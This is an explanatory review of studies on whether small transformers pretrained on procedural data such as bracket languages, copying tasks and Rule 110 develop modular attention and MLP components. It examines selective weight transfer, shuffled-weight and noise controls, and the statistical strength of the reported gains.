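# Modularity in transformers trained on procedural data: what internal structure emerges

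## Procedural data and what counts as a module

Procedural data are sequences of symbols with no real-world meaning that a short program generates by a fixed rule. Examples include strings of balanced brackets, lists followed by their own copies, and the successive rows of a cellular automaton. Researchers train small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) on such sequences because they know the full rule and can examine whether and how the trained network implements it. Much of this work is about whether the network is modular, with separate parts doing separate jobs, or spreads every job over all of its weights.

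In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call data "procedural" if an explicit algorithm generated it and "synthetic" if a trained model did, such as another language model. A children's story written by a chatbot is synthetic in this sense. Nobody can write down the rule that generated it, and it contains vocabulary, facts and the chatbot's mistakes. The terms aren't always used this strictly. The same paper's abstract refers to "synthetic data, generated procedurally", so readers can't tell from the word "synthetic" alone which kind a paper means.

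Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, add the term "semantic data" for ordinary text, code and informal mathematics. Procedural pretraining is a first, usually short, phase of training on procedural data before the model is trained on its target data. Researchers then train the model on a small diagnostic task, such as recall or addition, to find out which skill that phase has helped. Procedural data and diagnostic tasks differ in how they are used, and Jiang and colleagues use sorting as both.

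### Six rules

The table shows an example of each rule Shinnick and colleagues used. An arrow stands for the separator token between input and answer, and P means "pop", the instruction to remove the top item of a stack.

| Rule | Example | What a model has to track |
|---|---|---|
| k-Dyck (nested brackets of k kinds) | `( [ { } ] )` | Which brackets are open, and in what order they opened |
| k-Dyck Shuffle (unnested brackets) | `( [ { ] ) }` | How many brackets of each kind are open |
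| STACK | `1 2 3 P → 2 1` | What remains on the stack, from top to bottom |
| IDENTITY | `1 2 3 → 1 2 3` | How far the copy has got |
| SET | `1 2 2 → 1 2` | Which tokens have already appeared |
| Rule 110 | `00010`, `00110`, `01110`, `11010` | Each cell and its two neighbours in the current row |

The two bracket languages use the same symbols but require different kinds of memory. After `( [ {`, k-Dyck allows only `}` as a closing bracket, because the last bracket opened must close first. The Shuffle variant allows any of the three closing brackets, so a model can keep a separate counter for each kind of bracket and doesn't need to remember the order in which they opened. In both languages the next token is partly random, so the best a model can do is assign the right probabilities. The k-Dyck generator, for example, opens a new bracket with probability 0.49 at each step until the space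 left in the 128-token sequence is just enough to close the brackets still open.

In STACK, IDENTITY and SET, the input fully determines the tokens after the separator, and only those tokens count towards the training loss. Training starts with inputs of two or four tokens and lengthens them by two whenever accuracy reaches 99%, up to a length of 20.

Rule 110 is an elementary cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones in which every cell updates at once. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are 1. The example treats everything beyond the edges as 0. Although simple, the rule is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. The model receives each row of 100 cells as a single vector at a single position and has to predict the next row.

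### Inside a small transformer

The networks in these experiments are decoder-only transformers, which process a sequence from left to right and output a probability for each possible next token at every position. The standard model of Shinnick and colleagues is tiny. It has two blocks with four attention heads each, and it represents each position with 16 numbers.

Processing starts with the embeddings, which turn each token into a vector and add information about its position. This vector begins the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every later layer reads from and adds to. A block consists of an attention layer and then an MLP layer. If $x$ stands for the residual stream at all positions, and one leaves out a normalisation step, a block computes

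$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

The attention layer moves information between positions. At every position, each head computes three short vectors called the query, key and value. The head compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to produce weights that sum to one. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what the head writes. The MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately.

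After the last block an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into probabilities. Training lowers the next-token loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t \in O} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

where $O$ is the set of positions that count. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually follows. Nothing in the formula rewards separate parts, so any modularity that appears is a by-product of the task, the architecture and the course of training.

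IDENTITY and Rule 110 appear to place opposite demands on the attention and MLP layers. Copying requires almost no computation on the tokens themselves, but attention has to retrieve each one from an earlier position. A row of Rule 110 contains everything that determines the next row, so the MLP layers could in principle do the whole update. This is a reason to expect different rules to train different layers, but it doesn't prove that they do.

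### Three objects under one name

Broadly, a module is a part of a network that does an identifiable job and that researchers can remove, move or reuse with limited effect on the rest. Researchers apply the word to quite different parts.

The coarsest choice of module is all the weights of one component type. Shinnick and colleagues write a transformer as $(E, A, F)$, where $E$ is the embedding weights, $A$ the attention weights and $F$ the MLP weights. They can then copy only $A$ or only $F$ into a fresh model, a method called selective transfer. The architecture already defines these modules, so finding them requires no search. But $A$ contains every head in every layer, so a skill that transfers with $A$ might depend on one head or on all of them.

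A module can also be a subnetwork, some subset of heads or individual weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, find such subsets by freezing a trained network and learning a mask, a 0 or 1 for every weight. They train the mask on a single task, with a penalty on the weights it keeps, and the remaining weights form the subnetwork for that task. They mask weights rather than neurons because two computations may pass through the same neuron but use different weights. Pruning studies on transformers use much the same method.

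Finally, a module can be a set of directions in the residual stream. Suppose a network stores two unrelated numbers, $a$ in one neuron and $b$ in another. If the plane spanned by these neurons is rotated by 45 degrees, they hold $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Each neuron now responds to both numbers, so inspecting neurons one by one won't show that the numbers are stored separately. But $a$ and $b$ still lie along two perpendicular directions, and one can erase either without changing the other. Such an encoding is called a factored representation when the quantities are independent hidden processes that generate the data.

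In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) measured how much a network's apparent modularity depends on how its activity is described. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on eleven cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of them, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Their index is high when damage to one part of the network harms only one task and damage to another part harms only the other. In networks with the tanh activation function, the index was 0.00 when they assigned whole neurons to tasks, 0.37 when they could first rotate the activity space, and 0.47 when they could also stretch and skew it. In networks with the softplus activation function, assigning whole neurons gave 0.59 without any transformation. Because a flexible enough transformation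 might find a split in almost anything, they scored every split by switching off the candidate part (ablation) and testing the network on data not used in the search.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that transformers trained on sequences from several independent hidden processes represented the processes in perpendicular directions. The heads that updated these directions could still be shared, so separate directions do not imply separate heads. Sharing is possible because the residual stream adds the heads' outputs, and the loss constrains only their total. If the activation along a direction must change by 1, one head can supply the whole change, two heads can supply 0.5 each, or one can write 3 and another −2.

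Heads may be poor module boundaries in language models too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a way of splitting weight matrices into simpler pieces. Most of the pieces that form queries and keys had non-zero weights in every head of the layer. The paper rightly treats this as only weak evidence of computation across heads, since a non-zero weight may not have an important effect.

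### Wiring and function

These definitions specify what a module is made of but not what makes it a module. Structural modularity means that neurons form groups with strong connections within each group and weak connections to neurons outside it. Functional modularity means that parts do separate jobs.

The standard early example of the structural kind is Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treated a trained image classifier as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links. An algorithm then divided the graph into $k$ clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and they scored the division by its normalised cut:

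$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

The numerator is the total weight of the links that leave cluster $i$, and the denominator is the total weight attached to its neurons. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives roughly the share of a cluster's link weight that crosses its border. Some clustering arises just from having a few large weights and many small ones, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks too.

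The study's networks for handwritten digits were trained with dropout (random silencing of neurons during training) and then pruned of 90% of their weights. With ten clusters, their n-cut averaged 6.69, against 7.42 for the shuffled versions, and each of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles. The effect is reliable but rather small: about 67% of the link weight crosses a cluster border, compared with 74% in the shuffled versions. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the forerunner of this study, called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

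Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters come from independent computations, and tested this with images of two digits side by side. Networks trained to add two unrelated digits modulo 10 were more clusterable than networks trained on images where both halves showed the same digit, but only relative to their shuffles, not in absolute terms. Csordás and colleagues objected that the n-cut uses only the weights, so such clusters need not correspond to separate functions.

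Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested the objection directly by building the structure in. They joined two recurrent modules of 25 neurons, gave each its own digit to recognise, and varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between them that were present. For this network, the usual measure of structural modularity is $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$, which cannot exceed 0.5. Even above $Q = 0.4$, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist, the modules specialised only weakly. Clear specialisation needed almost complete isolation. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise reports that enforcing clusterability lowered accuracy and gave the clusters no meaningful roles. Wiring may still help researchers decide where to look. *Quantifying Local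 Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) recommends partitioning the neurons automatically to screen for groups worth closer study.

### Separability, reuse and the known rule

Most claims of functional modularity rest on one of two tests, separability or reuse. The test for separability is whether removing a part impairs one function and spares the others. A single result of this kind is weak evidence, because the function that failed may have been more fragile than the rest. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing a different part produces the reverse pattern. The test for reuse is whether the same part performs a given function wherever that function is needed.

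A network can use separate weights for different functions and still fail to reuse weights when the same function is needed twice. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, from separate inputs to separate outputs, a task that a single adder could have handled. When they removed the weights that a recurrent network needed for the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell to 2% while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%, so the network had learned addition twice. They suggest that sending data to a shared adder is hard to learn when the same weights must both route the data and transform them. Transformers apply the same weights at every position, which is one form of reuse, but two layers can still learn the same operation separately.

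Researchers also call it reuse when they move part of a network themselves, and what the result shows depends on whether they then retrain the model. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, extracted task-specific subnetworks and recombined them, without retraining, to rebuild a composite computation that the original network had learned. Selective transfer is a more lenient test because the whole new model trains after researchers copy the weights in. A gain shows that the copied weights were a good starting point, but they may have changed substantially during that training.

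When researchers know the rule that generates the data, they can produce unlimited examples with known correct answers, look for specific quantities inside the network (such as the top of the stack or the count of open brackets), and construct inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. But knowing the rule doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, because different algorithms can give the same outputs. For example, sequences generated by the Fibonacci rule $x_t = x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}$ also obey $x_t = 2x_{t-1} - x_{t-3}$, so a model that predicts them perfectly could be using either formula. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) warns that models trained on several recurrence rules may rely on equivalent formulas or algebraic shortcuts.

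Shortcuts can suit the transformer architecture. To track a bit that flips whenever a certain symbol appears, the obvious program updates the bit one symbol at a time. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed that a single transformer layer can instead count all the flips in parallel with attention and use the MLP to check whether the total is odd. They proved that every finite-state machine has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only logarithmically with sequence length, and found that ordinary training produces shortcuts for a wide variety of machines. The learned shortcuts tended to fail on sequences longer than those in training.

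Transformers with the same architecture can learn two different algorithms for the same rule. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort, typically 16 numbers at a time, and varied only the initial weights. All the models they compared sorted perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, some models kept their full accuracy, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero. The models that did not need the second layer failed on runs of consecutive integers, which rarely occur in random lists of 16, and on longer lists, where close neighbours are common.

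Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, concludes that studying a single trained network may reveal little beyond the accidents of its own training, and so looks for structure that recurs across many networks. In transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before, Schiffman found a three-dimensional subspace that was necessary and sufficient for the task. The subspaces in different models were nearly perpendicular to each other, but the dynamics inside them had the same spectrum in every model.

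## Small transformers trained on one rule each: which weights carry the skill

Shinnick and colleagues looked for modules by transferring selected weights. They trained their two-block transformer of width 16 on a single rule, copied some or all of its weights into a new model, and then trained the whole new model on one diagnostic task for 10,000 steps. They ran each experiment with ten seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices) and reported the mean accuracy and standard deviation.

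Four of the tasks used this small model. HAYSTACK tests recall. The model reads 30 marker-value pairs, then is given one of the markers again and must output its value. ADDITION uses two five-digit numbers written in the usual order. REVERSED ADDITION uses two ten-digit numbers written backwards, so the model can start with the units and carry as it goes. In SORTING, the model must put ten numbers between 0 and 99 in ascending order. For addition and sorting, accuracy is measured per output token, so a model can score 60% while getting few whole answers right.

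A bracket model saw up to 256 million sequences in pretraining, compared with 10 million examples of the diagnostic task. The method descriptions include the ten seeds only for the diagnostic phase. If all ten runs started from the same pretrained model, the published deviations leave out variation between pretraining runs. That variation could be large, since Gatmiry and colleagues found that the initial weights alone can determine which of two sorting algorithms a transformer learns.

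Jiang and colleagues republished the same figures in 2026 and added three rules to this experiment: REVERSE (output the list backwards), UNION (merge two lists and drop the repeats) and DELETE (remove every copy of a given token). The two teams overlap and the shared figures are identical, so the later paper extends the first experiment rather than replicating it.

### Full transfer

Using the notation $T = (E, A, F)$ for embeddings, attention weights and MLP weights, and the subscripts "pre" and "rand" for pretrained and random weights, the kinds of transfer are

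$$T_{\text{full}} = (E_{\text{pre}}, A_{\text{pre}}, F_{\text{pre}}), \quad T_{\text{attn}} = (E_{\text{rand}}, A_{\text{pre}}, F_{\text{rand}}), \quad T_{\text{mlp}} = (E_{\text{rand}}, A_{\text{rand}}, F_{\text{pre}}).$$

The baseline is $(E_{\text{rand}}, A_{\text{rand}}, F_{\text{rand}})$, a model that starts entirely from random weights.

With full transfer, the best rule depends on the task. Pretraining on 4-Dyck (nested brackets of four kinds) raised HAYSTACK from 11.3%, the score with random initialization, to 98.3%. Pretraining on 16-Dyck raised ADDITION from 59.1% to 87.8%, and 8-Dyck raised SORTING from 82.7% to 98.7%. Small changes to a rule can change the results a lot. SORTING reached only 56.3% with 4-Dyck instead of 8-Dyck, and HAYSTACK scored between 7.3% and 18.6% with the three Shuffle languages, whose brackets need not nest. Shinnick and colleagues list the difference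 between nested and unnested brackets among their open questions.

Pretraining on the wrong rule often does harm. A model pretrained on IDENTITY, which is simply copying the input, scored 19.9% on SORTING, about a quarter of the score from a random start. Pretraining on UNION gave an even lower score, 16.9%, and didn't help with any of the other three tasks. Yet UNION was the best rule for multiplying five-digit numbers, raising accuracy from 42.7% to 63.5%. That test used a larger model, with four blocks and a width of 512, and only three seeds. None of the original six rules gave a clear gain on multiplication. The best of them, 4-Dyck, reached 46.7%, which is within the noise.

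### Recall and the attention layers

Selective transfer had its most striking results on HAYSTACK. The table shows mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over ten seeds. Models that started from random weights scored 11.3 ± 0.4.

| Pretraining rule | Full transfer | Attention only | MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Dyck | 98.3 ± 1.1 | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| 16-Dyck Shuffle | 18.6 ± 26.3 | 16.5 ± 10.6 | 8.9 ± 0.9 |
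| IDENTITY | 18.8 ± 14.3 | 99.0 ± 1.7 | 7.0 ± 0.9 |
| REVERSE | 33.3 ± 22.4 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 7.3 ± 1.2 |
| STACK | 55.2 ± 39.3 | 98.9 ± 0.8 | 7.1 ± 0.6 |
| DELETE | 52.6 ± 22.4 | 91.8 ± 3.5 | 8.4 ± 0.8 |
| SET | 18.9 ± 26.6 | 88.9 ± 27.1 | 8.3 ± 0.7 |
| UNION | 9.8 ± 1.1 | 11.7 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.7 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 ± 0.5 | 11.6 ± 1.0 | 8.7 ± 1.0 |

For five of the rules, transferring only part of the network works much better than transferring all of it. IDENTITY shows the largest gain, from 18.8% with full transfer to 99.0% with attention only. Learning to copy plausibly prepares attention for recall because both tasks can use the same operation, which is to find an earlier occurrence of a token and take the token after it. To continue a copy, a model can look in the original list for the token it has just written. To answer a HAYSTACK query, it has to find the earlier occurrence of the marker.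 Interpretability researchers call an attention head that performs this operation an induction head.

This account doesn't explain why UNION's attention layers are useless for recall, even though UNION requires much the same look-up as SET. The cause could be chance variation in a single pretraining run, or something about the longer, two-list format.

The deviations are large because models tend either to learn the task or to fail at it. SET with full transfer scores 18.9 ± 26.6, and nine runs near 10.5% with one near 95% would give about these figures. The attention-only result (88.9 ± 27.1) fits nine runs near 97.5% and one failure near 12%. The mean is therefore best read as a rough success rate. Pretrained SET attention seems to make success likely, while a random start apparently never succeeds within 10,000 steps. A longer run might succeed without any pretraining, so the experiment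 doesn't show whether the small model lacks the skill or would learn it slowly.

4-Dyck's full transfer is as good as IDENTITY's attention-only transfer, but its attention layers alone score 11.6% and its MLPs alone 8.7%, no better than random. The other successful Dyck models follow the same pattern. With 16-Dyck, ADDITION reaches 87.8% with everything copied, 59.2% with attention only and 60.0% with MLPs only, against 59.1% for a random start. With 8-Dyck, SORTING falls from 98.7% with everything copied to 71.4% with attention only and 72.8% with MLPs only. These Dyck models give the best full-transfer results on three of the four tasks, yet neither their attention weights nor their MLP weights alone carry the skill they learned from brackets.

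### The embeddings change too

Attention-only transfer discards both the trained MLPs and the trained embeddings, and it raises IDENTITY's score from 18.8% to 99.0%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the increase to discarding the MLPs, which they think contain structure that does not transfer, but discarding the embeddings could explain it equally well.

In a model this narrow, the embeddings are a large part of the network. With the usual GPT-2 proportions, a block of width $d$ has $4d^2$ attention weights and $8d^2$ MLP weights, excluding biases. Two blocks of width 16 therefore have 2,048 attention weights and 4,096 MLP weights. A vocabulary of 100 tokens adds 1,600 embedding weights, and the position embeddings add more.

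Full transfer also replaces every token embedding with the average of the pretrained ones, because the tokens of a pretraining rule have no counterparts in the diagnostic task. A fully transferred model therefore starts with the same vector for every token and can't distinguish one marker from another until training separates them. An attention-only model starts with a different random vector for each token, which may be a better starting point.

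Position vectors add another difference, because the researchers copied them only if the pretraining context was long enough for the new task. A HAYSTACK input has 61 tokens. The bracket sequences had 128, but the longest IDENTITY sequence had 41 (20 tokens, a separator and 20 more). The 4-Dyck models therefore probably kept their trained position vectors on HAYSTACK, while the IDENTITY models probably did not. If so, 4-Dyck would lose those vectors when only its attention layers are transferred.

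Each of the three components can be pretrained or random, which makes eight possible starting points, and the two papers report four of them. The embeddings are pretrained only when everything else is, so no run, including those in the appendices of the 2026 paper, separates their effect from that of the MLPs. Two further runs would help a lot to separate the two: $(E_{\text{pre}}, A_{\text{pre}}, F_{\text{rand}})$, which drops only the pretrained MLPs, and $(E_{\text{rand}}, A_{\text{pre}}, F_{\text{pre}})$, which drops only the pretrained embeddings.

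Identical token vectors alone aren't enough to ruin performance, because 4-Dyck also started with them and reached 98.3%. IDENTITY's MLPs alone can't do much harm either, at least on SORTING, where they scored 74.5% in an otherwise random model. Its attention layers alone scored 91.3% on the same task, yet the full transfer scored 19.9%. The damage must come from the embeddings or from the way the trained parts interact.

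*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, by Zhong and Andreas (2024), shows how much embeddings can do. They trained only the embeddings and the unembedding, on the task itself, and left all attention and MLP weights at their random starting values. The HAYSTACK and REVERSED ADDITION tasks come from their code. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs for two-block models.

| Width and training | HAYSTACK | REVERSED ADDITION |
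|---|---|---|
| 1,024, embeddings only | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1,024, all weights | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 16, embeddings only | 7.5% | 26.6% |
| 16, all weights | 12.0% | 67.5% |

At width 1,024, none of the layers had learned recall, yet the random heads produced an induction pattern. In the first layer, each value attended to its marker, and in the second, the query attended to the right value. A head's behavior therefore depends on the vectors that reach it as well as on its own weights. So a skill "in the attention layers" also depends on suitable embeddings, which the new model has to learn after the transfer.

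Zhong and Andreas attribute their result to "subspace selection". A wide random network computes many functions in different directions of its residual stream, and trained embeddings steer the activity into a few directions where the network already computes the right function. To test this, they had random networks of width 512 imitate small target networks. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then to 32. Subspace selection would explain why embedding-only training fails at width 16, since a random network that narrow has very few subspaces to choose from.

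When the position vectors were left random and untrained, accuracy on REVERSED ADDITION fell from 100% to 48.5%, but accuracy on HAYSTACK stayed at 98.5%. This weakens the idea that 4-Dyck's recall depends on its trained position vectors, though a model with 16 dimensions has much less capacity to compensate for bad ones.

On HAYSTACK, pretraining on procedural data gives a small model a skill that a wider one would learn anyway. Without procedural data, a fully trained model of width 16 scores about 12%, while one of width 1,024 scores 100%. Jiang and colleagues chose small models so that size alone would not solve the tasks.

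### Do MLPs carry reversed addition?

Both papers report that attention carries the benefit except on REVERSED ADDITION, where MLP-only and full transfer beat attention-only transfer. This comparison is mostly correct, but it leaves out the random start, which scored 76.4 ± 23.2.

| Pretraining rule | Full transfer | Attention only | MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-Dyck | 83.5 ± 0.6 | 49.1 ± 20.3 | 64.0 ± 26.4 |
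| 8-Dyck Shuffle | 90.1 ± 5.9 | 63.3 ± 18.1 | 65.8 ± 24.8 |
| STACK | 34.9 ± 0.2 | 42.1 ± 8.1 | 74.4 ± 24.7 |
| IDENTITY | 42.7 ± 0.9 | 45.2 ± 3.7 | 71.7 ± 29.2 |
| SET | 44.6 ± 5.1 | 54.4 ± 10.4 | 71.2 ± 23.7 |
| Rule 110 | 91.1 ± 16.1 | 75.5 ± 27.2 | 70.5 ± 31.6 |

The MLP-only scores range from 64.0% to 74.4%, all below the score from a random start. The three rules added in 2026 show the same pattern, with MLP-only scores of 55.2% for DELETE, 72.3% for UNION and 75.8% for REVERSE.

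Standard errors help to judge differences like these. For two groups of ten runs with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the difference between their means is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{10}}.$$

Chance alone often produces a difference of one standard error, but rarely one of three or more. The estimate is rough when a few runs succeed and the rest fail, but it still separates the large effects from the doubtful ones.

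The lowest MLP-only score in the table, 64.0% for 16-Dyck, is 12.4 points below the random start, or 1.1 standard errors. So for these six rules, pretrained MLPs are about as good as random ones. Pretrained attention can be much worse than random. With IDENTITY's attention layers, the model scores 31.2 points below the random start, a gap of 4.2 standard errors. MLP-only transfer scores best because it leaves out attention layers that interfere with addition, and there is no sign that the MLPs themselves carry a useful skill.

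Shinnick and colleagues report the results of transferring only the MLP weights for 24 pairs of a rule and a task, and it never beats a random start by even one standard error. Transferring only the attention weights clearly succeeds in several cases. Besides the results on HAYSTACK, attention weights trained on SET raise ADDITION from 59.1% to 81.1% (4.9 standard errors) and SORTING from 82.7% to 98.1% (4.1).

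Full transfer from Rule 110 or 8-Dyck Shuffle may help with REVERSED ADDITION, but even these gains are only 1.6 and 1.8 standard errors. Results from random initialisation vary too much for ten runs to settle whether it helps. Such variation is common when plain transformers learn algorithmic tasks. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) finds that transformers with optimised non-linear functions learn faster than plain ones and vary less from seed to seed. Most of the improvement came from changing the MLPs' non-linearity, and little from changing attention. MLPs can therefore make a large difference to how easily a transformer learns such tasks, even though copying pretrained MLP weights made no difference here.

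### Noise and shuffled weights

Pretraining might help simply because a long first phase leaves the weights at a better scale, since transformers are sensitive to the size of their initial weights. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, had already found that scale matters. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter transformer on tasks including SET and IDENTITY, then kept only the mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix and drew new random weights to match. Averaged over six tasks, most of them involving text, pretraining on SET gave 65% of the benefit of pretraining on ordinary text. The statistics alone gave 39%, and lowering a single number, the initial value of the normalisation parameters before each attention layer, gave 21%.

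Shinnick and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test. They took the best pretrained start for each task and shuffled the weights at random within each layer. Shuffling keeps every value, and so the whole distribution of sizes, but destroys the pattern of which weight connects what. The share of the gain that survives is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after shuffling} - \text{accuracy from a random start}}{\text{accuracy with intact weights} - \text{accuracy from a random start}}.$$

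For HAYSTACK this is $(17.2 - 11.3)/(98.9 - 11.3)$, or about 7%.

| Task | Pretrained weights used | Random start | Intact | Shuffled | Gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAYSTACK | STACK, attention only | 11.3 | 98.9 | 17.2 | 7% |
| ADDITION | 16-Dyck, full | 59.1 | 87.8 | 61.0 | 7% |
| REVERSED ADDITION | 8-Dyck Shuffle, full | 76.4 | 90.1 | 82.9 | 47% |
| SORTING | 8-Dyck, full | 82.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 72% |

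For recall and ordinary addition, the benefit depends almost entirely on the arrangement of the weights. For sorting, shuffled weights still beat a random start by 11.5 points (2.9 standard errors), so most of the benefit from 8-Dyck comes from weights of a suitable size. That part of the gain shouldn't be called a module, because shuffled weights have no parts that do a particular job. The remaining 4.5 points do depend on the arrangement. The 47% for reversed addition means very little, because the shuffled score can't be distinguished from the score for either the random start or the intact weights.

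The other control adds random noise to every pretrained weight. HAYSTACK stayed at 98.6% with noise of standard deviation 0.01, but fell to 50.8% at 0.05 and 32.9% at 0.10. ADDITION declined similarly. The researchers describe the decline as consistent, but REVERSED ADDITION fell from 90.1% to 74.0%, rose to 91.0%, and then fell to 83.6%.

Noise is also a less clean test than shuffling, because it makes the weights larger as well as less precise. GPT-2's initial weights typically have a standard deviation of 0.02, so noise of 0.10 is five times that. On SORTING, noise of this size lowered accuracy to 37.9%, below the 82.7% of a random start. Erasing what the model had learned would not by itself make it worse than a random start. The shuffled weights, which kept their original sizes, scored 94.2% on the same task.

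### Shuffled data and sharp attention

Jiang and colleagues also shuffled the data instead of the weights. For each task they took the best rule, put the tokens of every training sequence in random order and pretrained a model on the result. This preserves how often each token appears but removes the rule. The models scored 10.3% on HAYSTACK, 52.0% on ADDITION, 65.0% on REVERSED ADDITION and 69.9% on SORTING, no better than a random start on any task. This rules out longer training alone as the reason pretrained models do better. Their project page reports the same control for an image classifier, which reached 68.5% accuracy without pretraining, 72.0% after pretraining on brackets and 67.2% after pretraining on shuffled brackets.

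On SORTING, shuffled weights keep 72% of the gain, but shuffled data give none. So the model gets the helpful weight sizes by learning the rule, not just by training for a long time, even though most of their benefit no longer depends on what the rule was.

Another possible explanation is that pretraining makes attention sharper in general, so that heads concentrate on a few tokens instead of spreading their weight over many. Jiang and colleagues measured sharpness by the entropy of each head's attention weights $p_i$,

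$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is low when a few tokens receive nearly all the weight. After pretraining on STACK and training on HAYSTACK, five of the eight heads had an entropy near 0.8 and the other three were near 3.0. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to attending evenly to about 2 tokens and about 20 tokens.

The researchers then copied only three heads into a new model. The three sharpest worked as well as all eight, and in some cases better, while the three most diffuse gave no benefit over random attention. The useful structure in $A$ can therefore fit into three heads of width 4. But they identified the heads by their sharpness after training on the target task, so the result doesn't show how to find them in a freshly pretrained network.

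To test whether sharpness itself was the cause, Jiang and colleagues trained models on HAYSTACK from random weights, with a penalty that pushed three heads towards an entropy of 0.8. These models did far worse than models with STACK-pretrained heads. That makes sense, because recall depends on attending to the right token, and entropy measures only how many tokens a head attends to. The penalty might also have disturbed training in ways that pretraining does not, so the test is better evidence that sharpness is not enough on its own than that it plays no part. The researchers regard sharpness as a side effect of what the heads have learned.

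### Attention from one model, MLPs from another

If attention layers and MLPs hold separate skills, it should be possible to combine the attention layers of one model with the MLPs of another. Shinnick and colleagues tried this with attention layers from a SET model and MLPs from a Rule 110 model. Jiang and colleagues say the pair was chosen because the two models had complementary strengths. The combined model starts from $(E_{\text{rand}}, A_{\text{SET}}, F_{110})$. Each score comes from a separate copy trained only on that task, so no single network performs all four tasks.

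| Start | HAYSTACK | ADDITION | REVERSED ADDITION | SORTING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 59.1 ± 7.0 | 76.4 ± 23.2 | 82.7 ± 11.6 |
| SET attention only | 88.9 ± 27.1 | 81.1 ± 12.2 | 54.4 ± 10.4 | 98.1 ± 2.8 |
| Rule 110 MLPs only | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 63.1 ± 14.4 | 70.5 ± 31.6 | 77.1 ± 8.1 |
| Rule 110, full transfer | 10.5 ± 0.5 | 69.6 ± 7.9 | 91.0 ± 16.1 | 76.9 ± 1.4 |
| SET attention and Rule 110 MLPs | 94.4 ± 2.5 | 80.3 ± 13.9 | 82.9 ± 16.9 | 99.4 ± 0.2 |

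The combined model averages 89.3% over the four tasks, against 80.6% for SET attention alone and 57.4% for a random start, so it is clearly a good way to initialise a small transformer. But nearly all of its improvement over SET attention alone comes from REVERSED ADDITION. On HAYSTACK, ADDITION and SORTING, the two differ by less than 1.5 standard errors, and the 5.5-point difference on HAYSTACK could come from a single failed run.

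On reversed addition, the combined model scores 82.9%. This is 28.5 points (about 4.5 standard errors) above SET attention alone, so the Rule 110 MLPs certainly have an effect. But it is only 6.5 points (0.7 standard errors) above a random start, and it is below the full Rule 110 model. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the combined model gained a skill at the task. It shows that SET attention alone makes the task harder to learn, and that the Rule 110 MLPs remove most or all of this handicap.

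Adding the Rule 110 MLPs to random attention lowered the score on REVERSED ADDITION by 5.9 points, from 76.4% to 70.5%. If the MLPs had the same effect in any network, adding them to SET attention would have lowered the score to about 48.5%, but it raised the score by 28.5 points. Jiang and colleagues describe the effects of different procedural data as additive, but here the effect of the MLPs depends heavily on the attention layers they are combined with (the discrepancy is about 2.5 standard errors). MLPs that carried their own skill for addition should have helped with both kinds of attention.

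A more ordinary explanation is that SET attention needs MLP weights of a different size from the usual random ones. The Rule 110 model trained with a learning rate 250 times smaller than the SET model's and read whole rows of cells instead of tokens, so its MLP weights may well have an unusual distribution. The missing control is SET attention combined with shuffled Rule 110 MLPs. If this combination also brought REVERSED ADDITION back to about 80%, the result could be explained without anything the model had learned about cellular automata. Using MLPs from models trained on other rules would test whether Rule 110 matters. Combining Rule 110 attention with SET MLPs would show whether each skill follows the component that supposedly holds it.

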